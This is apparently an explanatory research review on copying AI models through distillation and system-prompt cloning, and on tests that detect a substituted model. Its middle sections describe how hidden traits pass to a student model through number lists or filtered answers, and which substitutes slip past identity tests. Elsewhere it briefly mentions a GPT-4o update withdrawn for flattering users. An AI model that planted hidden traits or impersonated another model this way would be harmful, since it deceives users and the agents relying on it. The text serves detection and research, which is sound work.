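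A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 stated that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance but can appear comparable on selected tests. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. A strong result like this does not show how much of the model's ability came from another company's answers.

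### A name that the answers never mentioned

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that users have seen some deployed models, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, give their name as Claude. People often take this as a sign that a developer copied Claude's answers and forgot to remove the name. An experiment from July 2026 shows that removing the name may not be enough to prevent this.

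The experimenters took 1,000 everyday requests from a public collection that includes human-written answers, and collected new answers to them from six assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They deleted every example that mentioned a model, a company or AI, about 1.2 per cent of the total, and trained open models on the rest. They trained some models on the human answers instead, to show how training itself changed the way a model identified itself. They then asked each trained model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, and used another model to sort its 176 replies by the name or maker given.

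OLMo-3-32B, an open base model, identified itself as Claude in 2.8 per cent of its replies after training on human answers, 52.8 per cent after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, and 54.0 per cent after training on Claude Sonnet 5's. GPT-4o's answers had a smaller effect because the model already often identified itself as OpenAI's assistant. It claimed to be GPT in 45.5 per cent of its replies after training on human answers and 70.5 per cent after training on GPT-4o's. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect.

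Models that developers had already trained as assistants varied much more. Qwen3.5-397B identified itself as Claude in 0.6 per cent of replies as released, 4.0 per cent after training on human answers and 40.3 per cent after training on Claude's answers. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed. The experimenters suspect that some developers train their models' identities more firmly than others, which would suppress the effect.

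Their explanation starts with pre-training. The web now contains many conversations with AI assistants, and in some of them the assistant gives its name. A base model trained on this text learns to associate an assistant's manner of writing with its name. Training on Claude's answers then makes the model write in Claude's manner, so when someone asks who it is, the most likely continuation is "Claude". Guo and colleagues describe a source of such associations in DeepSeek's base model. They trained it on ordinary web pages and books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

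Several observations fit this account. Across nine base models, the effects were larger in those with more recent training text. Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT, was the only one that did not call itself GPT more often after training on GPT-4o's answers. The pre-training text for OLMo-3 mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times, which may explain why training on DeepSeek's answers did not lead students to call themselves DeepSeek. Students also tended to name an older and better-known model than the one they had learned from, as they would if they recognised a model family's style from old web pages.

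To test whether the style of Claude's answers led the student models to call themselves Claude, the experimenters had another model rewrite the answers in crude "caveman" English without formatting. This removed nearly the whole effect in two of the three students. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect fell from 66 to 28 percentage points, so the content of the answers seems to have mattered as well in that model.

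A follow-up from August 2026, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, separated the writer of the training text from the assistant whose style it resembled. Its researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer in one another's style, and trained three student models on the results in 36 combinations. A classifier that identified the writer of ordinary answers 82.1 per cent of the time showed that both the teachers' text and the students' later writing had moved towards the imitated assistant. But the students' claims to be the imitated assistant rose by only 0.3 percentage points, while their claims to be the true writer stayed 17.7 points above the level after training on human answers.

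This result complicates the July explanation, since the students' style changed enough for the classifier to detect but the name they gave did not change. It does not refute the explanation, because in 35 of the 36 cases the classifier still found more of the true writer's style in the student than of any other, so the imitation may have been too weak to trigger a different association. The researchers repeated one of the strongest imitations with two more random starts. The students' writing moved 30.5 points towards GPT on average, but they did not claim to be GPT more often. DeepSeek-V3.1 was again an exception and sometimes took the imitated assistant's name.

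The July experiment is a small exploratory study. The experimenters ran each condition once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary with a different random seed. They asked only 22 identity questions, and eight replies to one question are less informative than replies to eight different ones. The follow-up found the same overall pattern, but in it, training on GPT-4o's answers made one Qwen model 25 percentage points less likely to call itself GPT. The large Claude effects are unlikely to be accidents of sampling, but small differences between models may be.

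### Whether the character comes with the name

The July experimenters made a first check of whether a copy that calls itself Claude also takes on Claude's opinions. They put 20 questions about politically sensitive Chinese subjects to the Qwen3.5-397B model trained on Claude's answers, asking each five times. Claude and GPT-4o almost never asserted the Chinese government's position, but the retrained Qwen asserted it far more often. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five answers on that subject, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 hedged in all five.

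This result counts against a strong reading of the persona account by Marks and colleagues, in which training a model on a character's answers also gives it the character's other traits. It is consistent with a weaker reading, in which some traits change together and others stay as earlier training left them. Qwen's developers may have trained it firmly on how to answer questions about these subjects, and 1,000 answers to everyday requests are unlikely to touch on them. The check also covers only one model and one area of opinion.

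Developers who want to give a model a whole character train it differently. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a method applied to three small open models and 11 personas. The researchers write a constitution, a document that sets out the character, then generate pairs of answers in which one suits the character better and train the model to prefer it. Finally, they train the model on text in which it reflects on itself. This material deals with the character directly. A collection of everyday answers shows only how the character handles ordinary requests, so a developer who copied them would get the manner that results from character training but few examples of the less common situations in which the character would behave distinctively.

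### Traits hidden in strings of numbers

The inherited name resembles subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers give a teacher model hidden instructions to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says "cat", although it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

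Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same model. Under certain conditions, any training on the teacher's outputs then moves the student's parameters in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared starting point matters, using small models whose pre-training they could compare. When teacher and student were identical Pythia models, 97 per cent of students had a higher probability of naming the teacher's animal than every student in a control group, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student came from different model families, only 14 per cent of students did, and their median gain was 2.5 points. Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a shared starting point, but it is much rarer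 and weaker without one.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason. A trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal state, and part of that direction is specific to the model. The researchers found that such a direction helped most in predicting text from the model it came from and helped less reliably with another model's text.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it could vanish when the hidden instructions changed between training and testing. In one experiment, a Qwen model produced the word "wolf" in 50.4 per cent of replies when the instructions matched and in 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed them, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. They concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of a training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

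*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this account. The researchers trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student whose parameters could all change freely named the cat 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for one whose training allowed only very restricted changes. With far more data, unrestricted training also passed on the preference. Developers often restrict training to limit side effects, but in this experiment the restriction strengthened one.

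Feng and colleagues also noticed that direct questions can fail to reveal an inherited trait. Many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet brought their teacher's animal into stories and other everyday answers. A copy may name its own maker when asked and still show other traits of the assistant it learned from.

Unlike subliminal learning, the inherited name does not depend on the two models sharing a starting point, which matters for impersonation. Claude's answers changed the name that OLMo and Qwen gave, though neither shares Claude's starting point. Ordinary prose can carry recognisable traces of its writer that random numbers cannot. Phantom transfer, an experiment by Draganov and colleagues that Feng and colleagues describe, is a closer parallel. A teacher with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary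 requests, and filters remove every answer that refers to the preference. The preference still passes to students from other model families. Later work found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers, so the filters had left subtle clues.

### Which traits carry over

Of the four things a copy may share with its target, style transfers most reliably. It transfers with modest amounts of text and between unrelated models, and crowd workers who compare answers by quality may be satisfied with style alone. A name can transfer even when no training example contains it, if the student's pre-training has already linked the name to the style, but firm identity training by the student's developer can prevent this. The July experimenters therefore regard a model's answer to "who are you?" as weak evidence of where its training data came from.

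A smaller model can learn narrow skills and methods of reasoning from a larger assistant's answers, and can come to reason better than its base model did. But none of these experiments shows a small model acquiring a large assistant's breadth of factual knowledge this way, and that is unlikely because a small model can store only a limited amount.

There is the least evidence on whether copies learn safety behaviour. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic text as they trained on more ChatGPT answers, and that they learned to decline some requests in a similar way. This supports the idea that general caution transfers, but the test measured offensive language, not how a copy would respond to a persistent request for dangerous instructions or to a person in crisis.

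## Whether people and AI agents notice a substitute

An imitation model can take on its target's style and sometimes its name. A wrong name is the clue an ordinary user is most likely to notice. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, measured how often models make mistakes about their own identity. They asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions, such as who had created it, ending each session at the first error. Another language model checked the replies. Because some developers seemed to have trained their models on the obvious questions, they questioned models from English-speaking countries in Chinese and Chinese models in English.

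Seven models, or 25.93 per cent, made at least one error under persistent questioning, so a casual user would probably see errors less often. Most errors (63.13 per cent) concerned the model's creator. Models almost never got their own names wrong, and Li and colleagues inferred that companies had fixed that fault after earlier publicity. The count of seven is slightly uncertain because the paper gives six elsewhere.

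Li and colleagues argue that these models were hallucinating, or producing plausible falsehoods, and were not copies of the models they named. They compared how often each model used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech when answering the same questions. Two versions of GPT-2 had very similar patterns, while the confused models differed clearly from the ones they named. This is good evidence against rebranding, since a service that secretly ran ChatGPT would show ChatGPT's word patterns, but much weaker evidence against distillation. A student model keeps many habits from its own pre-training, so its word patterns may differ from its teacher's. In the July 2026 experiment, open models began to call themselves Claude after training on about 1,000 of its answers. Hallucination and distillation also overlap, because a model trained on ordinary web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers may name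 OpenAI as its maker as a result.

### How users react to a wrong name

For the same paper, 208 adults who used language models answered an online survey. They marked the tasks they used a model for, 591 choices in all, then said which tasks they would still give to a model with each of several faults. Choices fell by 36.4 per cent, to 376, for a model that gave the wrong name for itself, and by 40.6 per cent for one that sent users to another company's documentation. Ordinary mistakes led to smaller falls, of 13.7 per cent for a model that treated 3.11 as greater than 3.8 and 28.3 per cent for one that answered the same question inconsistently.

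The loss depended heavily on the task. After the model gave a wrong name, the number of respondents willing to use it for education fell from 113 to 43, while the number willing to use it for entertainment rose from 65 to 72. About half said such confusion would make them disappointed in the company behind the model, and 29.81 per cent thought the likely cause was plagiarism of another model.

The respondents were mostly young, the questions were hypothetical, and the survey stated that the name was wrong. The answers show how people might react after discovering a substitute, but not how many would discover one. People would have no reason to react to a copy that passes as ChatGPT and calls itself ChatGPT.

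### Blind comparisons

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, and many users complained that the new model felt cold. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, then ran a double-blind comparison. Its 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations about subjects such as personal advice, in which both models replied under the labels A and B. They preferred GPT-4o in 48 per cent of conversations and GPT-5 in 43 per cent, and rated the other 9 per cent as ties. Surge AI called this a clear preference, but a split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in eight if the evaluators had no preference.

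An anonymous developer also built a website where anyone could vote between unlabelled answers from the two models. The developer told both models to write short replies without formatting because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which", according to an explanation quoted by VentureBeat. This suggests that people can sometimes recognise an assistant by its layout, though it is only one person's impression. But layout is among the things an imitation model copies best, as the 2023 imitation of ChatGPT showed.

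Neither comparison asked people to name the model, so both measure liking, as the crowd ratings of imitation models did. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) comes closer to testing recognition, but its participants only had to decide whether a person or an AI had written an article. In one round, experts read 30 human articles and 30 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their majority vote was right every time. One expert who had never used Claude caught only 80 per cent of its articles, and had relied more than the others on a list of typical AI words. Three others new to Claude each caught at least 96.7 per cent. Knowing which words an assistant uses most helps a reader spot it, but a copy trained on its answers would use the same words.

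### Attempts to recreate GPT-4o

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after the protests, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the retirement (OpenAI, 2026). Some users who had treated it as a companion or creative partner tried to move its character to other platforms. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users who saved chat logs, character descriptions, personality instructions and memories to take with them. PC Gamer (2026) reported that users often recommended Claude to one another. The Guardian reported that users could reproduce their companions' memories and quirks on other models but said that nothing compared to 4o.

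Few of these attempts involved training a new model, and those that did are poorly documented. In the forum post *Reconstructing GPT-4o-like Assistant*, Giorgi asked whether saved chats could teach Mistral 7B, a small open model, GPT-4o's personality and conversational flow. Another member replied that a full reconstruction would need a model with more than a trillion parameters. The exchange includes no results.

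Users' dissatisfaction is better documented. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28.18 per cent said that no alternative was equivalent. Some users wanted the original preserved, and one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish its parameters (量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026).

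Such reports can show which differences devoted users care about and that some people find the available replacements inadequate, but not how often a substitute would go unnoticed. People satisfied with a replacement have little reason to post about it, and everyone who posted knew that the original had gone. Some never tried a replacement. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) describes people who refused to move their custom companions when at least two Chinese platforms closed them in July 2026, because they believed the companions would no longer be the same.

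Users also disagreed about companions on models that had supposedly not changed. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, found that 22.22 per cent of discussions about models mentioned personality drift within a stable version. Some of these users may have been right. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that OpenAI's own service could substitute another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. However, OpenAI had announced the feature weeks earlier, so some of the complaints Wu counted may have come from people who had read about the switch rather than noticed it.

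### AI models that judge who wrote a text

The best AI models can now identify many other models from a single text, without reference samples. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 laboratories. They gave each text to five AI detectors, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked which model had written it.

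| Detector | Correct laboratory, all texts | Texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Texts from the other eight laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The top three detectors also attributed at least 89 per cent of texts by two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, to Claude. Suppose a buyer receives an equal mix of texts from Claude and Kimi K3 and accepts everything one of these detectors attributes to Claude. The buyer would accept nearly all the genuine texts and at least 89 per cent of the others, so at most about 53 per cent of the accepted texts would be genuine.

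A detector might name Claude because it doesn't recognise a newer model and falls back on a famous one. Desai and colleagues found signs of this with most open models mistaken for Claude, since the detectors' explanations mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits. But with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all three detectors noted the same dry wit as in Claude's texts, and Gemini 4 Argon also picked out the same spaced dashes. These traits appeared far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models, so the resemblance is probably real. It is consistent with Anthropic's distillation accusations, but a shared style does not prove where it came from.

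Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest detector, identified the exact model version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. An agent that pays for an expensive model and receives a cheaper one from the same company is therefore unlikely to notice from the writing alone.

### Recognising a partner, or oneself

Earlier experiments more closely resembled one agent dealing with another. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models a reply from another model and asked them to choose its family from a list. The replies covered mathematics, programming, summaries, dialogue, politics and moral questions. Models were best at recognising their own family, and many did so more than 90 per cent of the time. Among other families, GPT was the easiest to recognise, probably because so much of its text is in other models' training data.

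Models' apparent ability to recognise their own family's answers may partly be a habit of naming their own family. Choi and colleagues also report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false claims. GPT models scored 0.37 when identifying GPT's mathematics answers. With five equally common families, a model that always named its own family would score about 0.33.

Exposure during training mattered more. When the other model had come out before the judge's training data ended, the judge was right 33.8 per cent of the time. For newer models it was right 14.9 per cent of the time, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five families. Choi and colleagues used only 100 items from each set of questions and mostly one form of prompt, and the models were much weaker than those Desai tested.

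Studies disagree on whether models can recognise their own writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews three of them. One found that models could do this to some degree and improved with extra training; another found no consistent ability; and the third found that only some models did clearly better than chance. In *Know Thyself* (2025), most models scored below the 90 per cent baseline when asked whether they had written a text, largely because they almost never said yes. They did little better than chance when asked which of ten models had written a text.

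A model may process a substitute's text differently without being able to report the difference. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident about the next word (lower entropy) after reading their own text than after reading another model's, even when both wrote in the same character, such as a pirate. An agent's software could in principle use entropy to check whether a partner runs the same model. The gap might be smaller for a copy trained on the model's answers, but the experiment did not include one.

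### What a claimed name is worth to an agent

An agent usually learns its partner's name from the partner's own message or from a field that someone filled in. A deliberate impostor will always claim the genuine model's name, so the claim doesn't help tell them apart. Checking the writing style adds little if the impostor was trained on the original's answers. The conversation itself therefore gives an agent weak grounds for relying on the name, but the agent can reasonably do so when it trusts whoever set up the connection or when a third party vouches for the name through an identity standard for agents.

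Relying on the name matters because agents change their behaviour to suit the model named. When Choi and colleagues told one model which other model it was helping with mathematics, the accuracy of the weaker models receiving help rose by up to 10 per cent. Models that knew which model would judge their answers also tended to write answers that the judge preferred. The researchers always gave the true name, so their results don't show how much a false one would mislead an agent. An agent that believed a false name would presumably adapt to the wrong model.

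### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have given a purpose-built copy to people who know the original well without telling them which they were using. A fair test would give some participants the original throughout, to measure how often they mistook it for a substitute. It would also need long conversations, because a regular user may miss a difference in one reply but notice it after a week. An equivalent test for agents would have them interact live with a copy using the original's name, with some told to be suspicious and others given only a task.

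GPT-4o would suit such a test because many people know it well, but little time remains to run one. On 17 February 2026, OpenAI removed from its developer interface the last version that ChatGPT used, and it has not released a fixed copy. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), the remaining versions will shut down on 14 January 2027.

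## Tests that identify a model from its text

Automated tests compare a model's answers with answers gathered from known models, instead of relying on a person's memory of an assistant. Some classify writing style, and some ask questions that different models tend to answer differently. Others check statistically whether two batches of answers could have come from the same model.

### Recognising a writing style

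A style classifier is a program that reads a text and names the model that most probably wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, built one for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They sent the same prompts to all five assistants, collected 11,000 answers from each and set aside 1,000 of these for testing. On the remaining answers, they trained a text-embedding model, which converts similar texts into similar lists of numbers, to name the assistant that wrote each one. It named the right assistant for 97.1 per cent of the test answers, while guessing would be right for 20 per cent.

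Word choice provides most of the evidence. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often began with "according to the text". A new classifier trained on the answers with their words shuffled was still right 88.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that saw only the formatting, with "xxx" in place of the words, scored 73.1 per cent. Style also survived rewriting by another model, with accuracy of 91.4 per cent on paraphrased answers and 91.8 per cent on answers translated into Chinese. The first token of an answer was enough to identify the right assistant about half the time.

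The classifier needs no special questions, so a customer can run it on answers already received. It is also unlikely to report a substitution when the provider has only changed the model's settings. When Sun and colleagues varied how one model picked its next word, a classifier could barely tell the answers apart. But it has trouble distinguishing closely related models. Given answers from four sizes of one Qwen model, it identified the right size only 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A smaller model from the same family is an obvious choice for a reseller who wants to save money.

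An experiment by Sun and colleagues is directly relevant to imitation models. They removed one model at a time from the classifier's training data and had it label that model's answers. With Grok removed, it labelled 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's. The classifier has to choose a name from its list, so the label means only that the text resembles ChatGPT's more than that of the other models on the list.

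The other experiment used two base models, Llama and Gemma. Before further training, a classifier could tell their texts apart with 96.5 per cent accuracy. After the researchers trained both on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They also trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the two copies apart with 98.9 per cent accuracy. A model's style therefore depends more on who wrote its training text than on its base model, which agrees with the training experiments described earlier. Sun and colleagues did not check whether their five-way classifier would label a model trained on ChatGPT's outputs as ChatGPT, but these results make that likely.

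### Asking chosen questions

A tester who can query the service can choose questions likely to reveal the model. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) designed a set of such questions for applications whose operators do not disclose which model they use. A good question draws different answers from different model versions, but similar answers from the same version whatever instructions and settings the operator has chosen. The researchers began with about 50 candidates and used a search program to find eight that worked well together.

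Some test questions ask the model about itself, for example when its developers last updated it. The answers are often made up, but they tend to differ between versions. Other questions ask for harmful help, because refusals are worded differently from version to version and operators' instructions rarely change them. Among questions about identity, "Who created you?" worked best, although many models answer it wrongly. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identified itself as Phi, so the mistake helps to tell them apart.

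The test converts eight questions and their answers into embeddings, which a small neural network combines to pick one of 42 model versions. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on simulated applications with 60 different sets of operator instructions and varied settings, so that it would learn to ignore them. The network picked the right version more than 95 per cent of the time. A second form of the test produces a signature of 384 numbers and finds the closest match in a database. Anyone can add a new model to the database without retraining the network.

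Tracing a modified model to its original is harder. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested the signature tool on 22 modified models, and it ranked the correct original first in five cases and among the top three in eleven. The paper promotes a rival method, and the signature tool was not designed for this task, but the tool's accuracy on a list of known versions clearly does not carry over to modified models.

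*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used much simpler questions, such as asking for a random number between 1 and 100. Language models do not choose evenly. In 30 attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53 and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages, including a coin toss, a random city and a favourite colour. Most models answered each of the 40 resulting questions 30 times.

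For each question, the test compares how often two models give each answer. Let P and Q be the two sets of frequencies and M their average. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x)).

Like total variation distance, it runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for models that never give the same answer. A model that always answers 42 and one that always answers 47 are at distance 1. The coin-tossing models from the earlier example, which answer "heads" 70 and 60 per cent of the time, are only about 0.008 apart. The test averages the distance over all the questions and accepts a service's claim if the result is below a threshold.

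Bruckner measured the errors by splitting each model's answers into two halves, then comparing halves from the same model to simulate true claims and halves from different models to simulate false ones. Raising the threshold makes the test accept more claims, both true and false. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, both were 7.3 per cent, so the test would reject about 12 of the 165 true claims and accept nearly 2,000 of the 27,060 false ones.

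A second measure, the AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen true claim as more genuine than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted as the threshold changes.

Bruckner's test had an AUC of 0.971 when both halves came from the same mix of hosting companies. The AUC fell to 0.880 when the reference answers came from a different company hosting the same model. The typical distance was 0.140 between two halves from one source, 0.227 between companies hosting the same model, and 0.463 between different models. The test therefore tolerates most, but not all, differences in hosting. It excludes models that always reason before they answer, because their final word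 does not come directly from the probabilities the test is meant to measure. *Forty Questions* (2026), a later test, also identifies models from one-word answers.

### Comparing two batches of answers

A customer who has paid for a particular model only needs to know whether that model is answering, not which of 42 models is. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two batches of answers could have come from the same source.

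The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted source of the claimed model. For an open model, that source can be the published parameters running on the tester's own machine. Gao and colleagues mainly used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens, and collected an average of ten answers to each prompt from each source.

Next, the test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token. It takes the average count within the trusted batch, adds the average within the service's batch and subtracts twice the average between the batches. Suppose two trusted answers agree in 10 places on average, two of the service's answers in 12, and one of each in 8. The result is 10 + 12 − 16 = 6. If the same model had written both batches, all three averages would be about equal and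 the result would be close to zero.

Chance alone can produce a result above zero, so the tester has to find out how large such results tend to be. One way is to pool all the answers and split them at random into two new batches, repeating the split and the calculation many times. If the real result is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the test flags the service. This sets the false positive rate at 5 per cent, provided an honest service runs the same model in the same way as the trusted source.

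In simulations, the test detected altered versions of a model a median of 77.4 per cent of the time. The alterations included watermarks and quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save money. The test detected every swap between different models except within the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters. When the researchers trained a Llama model for a single pass through 1,000 extra examples, the test usually detected the change more than half the time.

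| Test | What the tester collects | Reported accuracy | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style classifier | Ordinary answers from the service, and 10,000 training answers from each known model | 97.1% correct among five assistants | No extra requests once someone has built the classifier |
| Eight chosen questions | One answer to each question | More than 95% correct among 42 versions | Eight requests |
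| One-word answers | About 240 answers, and a reference set from a trusted source | Equal error rate of 9.5% (7.3% with the full set of questions) | Between hundredths of a cent and a few cents |
| Comparison of batches | 250 answers from the service and 250 from a trusted source | Median of 77.4% of altered versions caught at a 5% false positive rate | Less than $1 |

The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because each describes a different task. Naming one of five unrelated assistants is much easier than noticing that a service is running a compressed version of the right model. The batch comparison is the most sensitive of these tests and therefore the least specific. In 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services, which showed that their answers differed from the published model's but not why. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a newer test that compares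 a reseller directly with the maker's official service and combines evidence from several kinds of question.

### Clones made from an assistant's instructions

An assistant can also be copied without training. Many commercial assistants consist of a general model and a system prompt, which contains the operator's hidden instructions. Anyone who obtains the prompt can use it with another model. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) investigated whether the owner of a system prompt could recognise such a clone from its answers.

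The study used four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-plus) and 250 questions from each of eight standard collections, covering subjects such as medicine, mathematics and news summaries. For each collection, the researchers wrote an original system prompt, a clone that paraphrased it, and an unrelated prompt for a different task in the same field. Each combination of original model, clone model and question collection was one scenario. There were 128 scenarios and 288,000 responses in total.

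For each question, the test averages the embeddings of three answers from the original assistant and measures how similar this average is to the same average for the suspected clone. Any two competent answers to a factual question will look alike, so the test subtracts the similarity between the original and an assistant with the unrelated prompt. A positive difference suggests that the suspected assistant is a clone.

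The AUC in this study is the probability that, on a randomly chosen question, the gap is larger for a clone than for an assistant with an unrelated prompt. It averaged 0.876 when the original and the suspect ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different ones. At 0.725, the unrelated assistant looks more like the original than the clone does in more than a quarter of comparisons. The cross-model AUC also varied with the model used at the detection stage, from 0.845 for Claude to 0.665 for Qwen.

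These figures are for single questions, and a tester can ask more. Chen and colleagues found a positive gap for clones on 78.6 per cent of questions, and calculated that a majority vote over 25 questions would catch more than 99.9 per cent of clones. The calculation doesn't cover innocent assistants. If their gaps fall evenly on either side of zero, as the study's assumptions imply, a majority vote would flag about half of them. Requiring 18 positive gaps out of 25 would reduce that to about 2 per cent and still catch about 85 per cent of clones, if the questions were independent. Questions from the same collection probably aren't, so a real test would need more of them.

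The test did no better than guessing in 11 of the 128 scenarios. Five of these came from a collection that the researchers' software had loaded incorrectly. In three others, the models answered in only a few words whether a text was positive or negative, which left little room for style. The remaining three involved news summaries by particular pairs of models.

The choice of prompt explained 24.4 per cent of the variation in answers on average, and 42.9 per cent for school mathematics problems. An honest company that adds its own instructions to a genuine model can therefore move its answers some way from the reference that an identification test uses.

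### When a model picks up another's style in conversation

These tests assume that a model's behavioural fingerprint stays the same from one conversation to the next. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (November 2026) found that a model continuing a conversation takes on some of the style of whichever model wrote the earlier replies.

Tian's main experiments used eight-turn conversations, where a turn is a user message and a reply. The opening requests came from public collections, and a script supplied the later user messages, so every model received the same ones. In some conversations, a single model wrote all the replies. In others, the model the service claimed to run wrote the first four, and a different model wrote the rest after being given the whole conversation so far. The claimed model was either Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

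Tian trained a classifier to recognise the writing styles of 11 models. The test flagged a fifth reply if the classifier rated it less like the claimed model's writing than about 95 per cent of that model's own fifth replies.

| Claimed model | Model that took over | Caught in its own conversation | Caught after taking over | Caught after retraining the classifier on takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
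| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | MiniMax M3 | 68% | 45% | 57% |

The loss was much larger when the claimed model was Claude Sonnet than when it was GPT-6.1 Sol, except when the substitute was MiniMax, which the classifier had not seen in training. Retraining on examples of takeovers helped most with DeepSeek, a substitute the classifier had already been trained on, and did little for Claude Haiku, which comes from the same company as Sonnet. A tester who doesn't know the substitute in advance can't rely on this retraining.

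When a new model took over a conversation, the odds that the classifier would attribute its reply to the claimed model rose nearly 700-fold on average. To find out what the new model was picking up, Tian changed the earlier replies and kept everything else fixed. When another model restated them in its own words, much of the effect disappeared. When a third model rewrote them in its own style, the new model's replies became more like that third model's. Direct copying explained little of the effect, since only 1.3 per cent of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies also occurred earlier in the conversation. The effect was still strong six turns after the change.

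Asking chosen questions avoided this problem but created another. Tian interrupted conversations at the fifth turn to ask for coin tosses, digits and other random choices. These questions caught every substitute, including those that had taken over from the claimed model, apparently because a substitute that picks up the claimed model's writing style doesn't also pick up its pattern of random choices. But long conversations also changed the choices of models that hadn't been replaced. When asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94 per cent of fresh conversations and 7 in 77 per cent of long ones.

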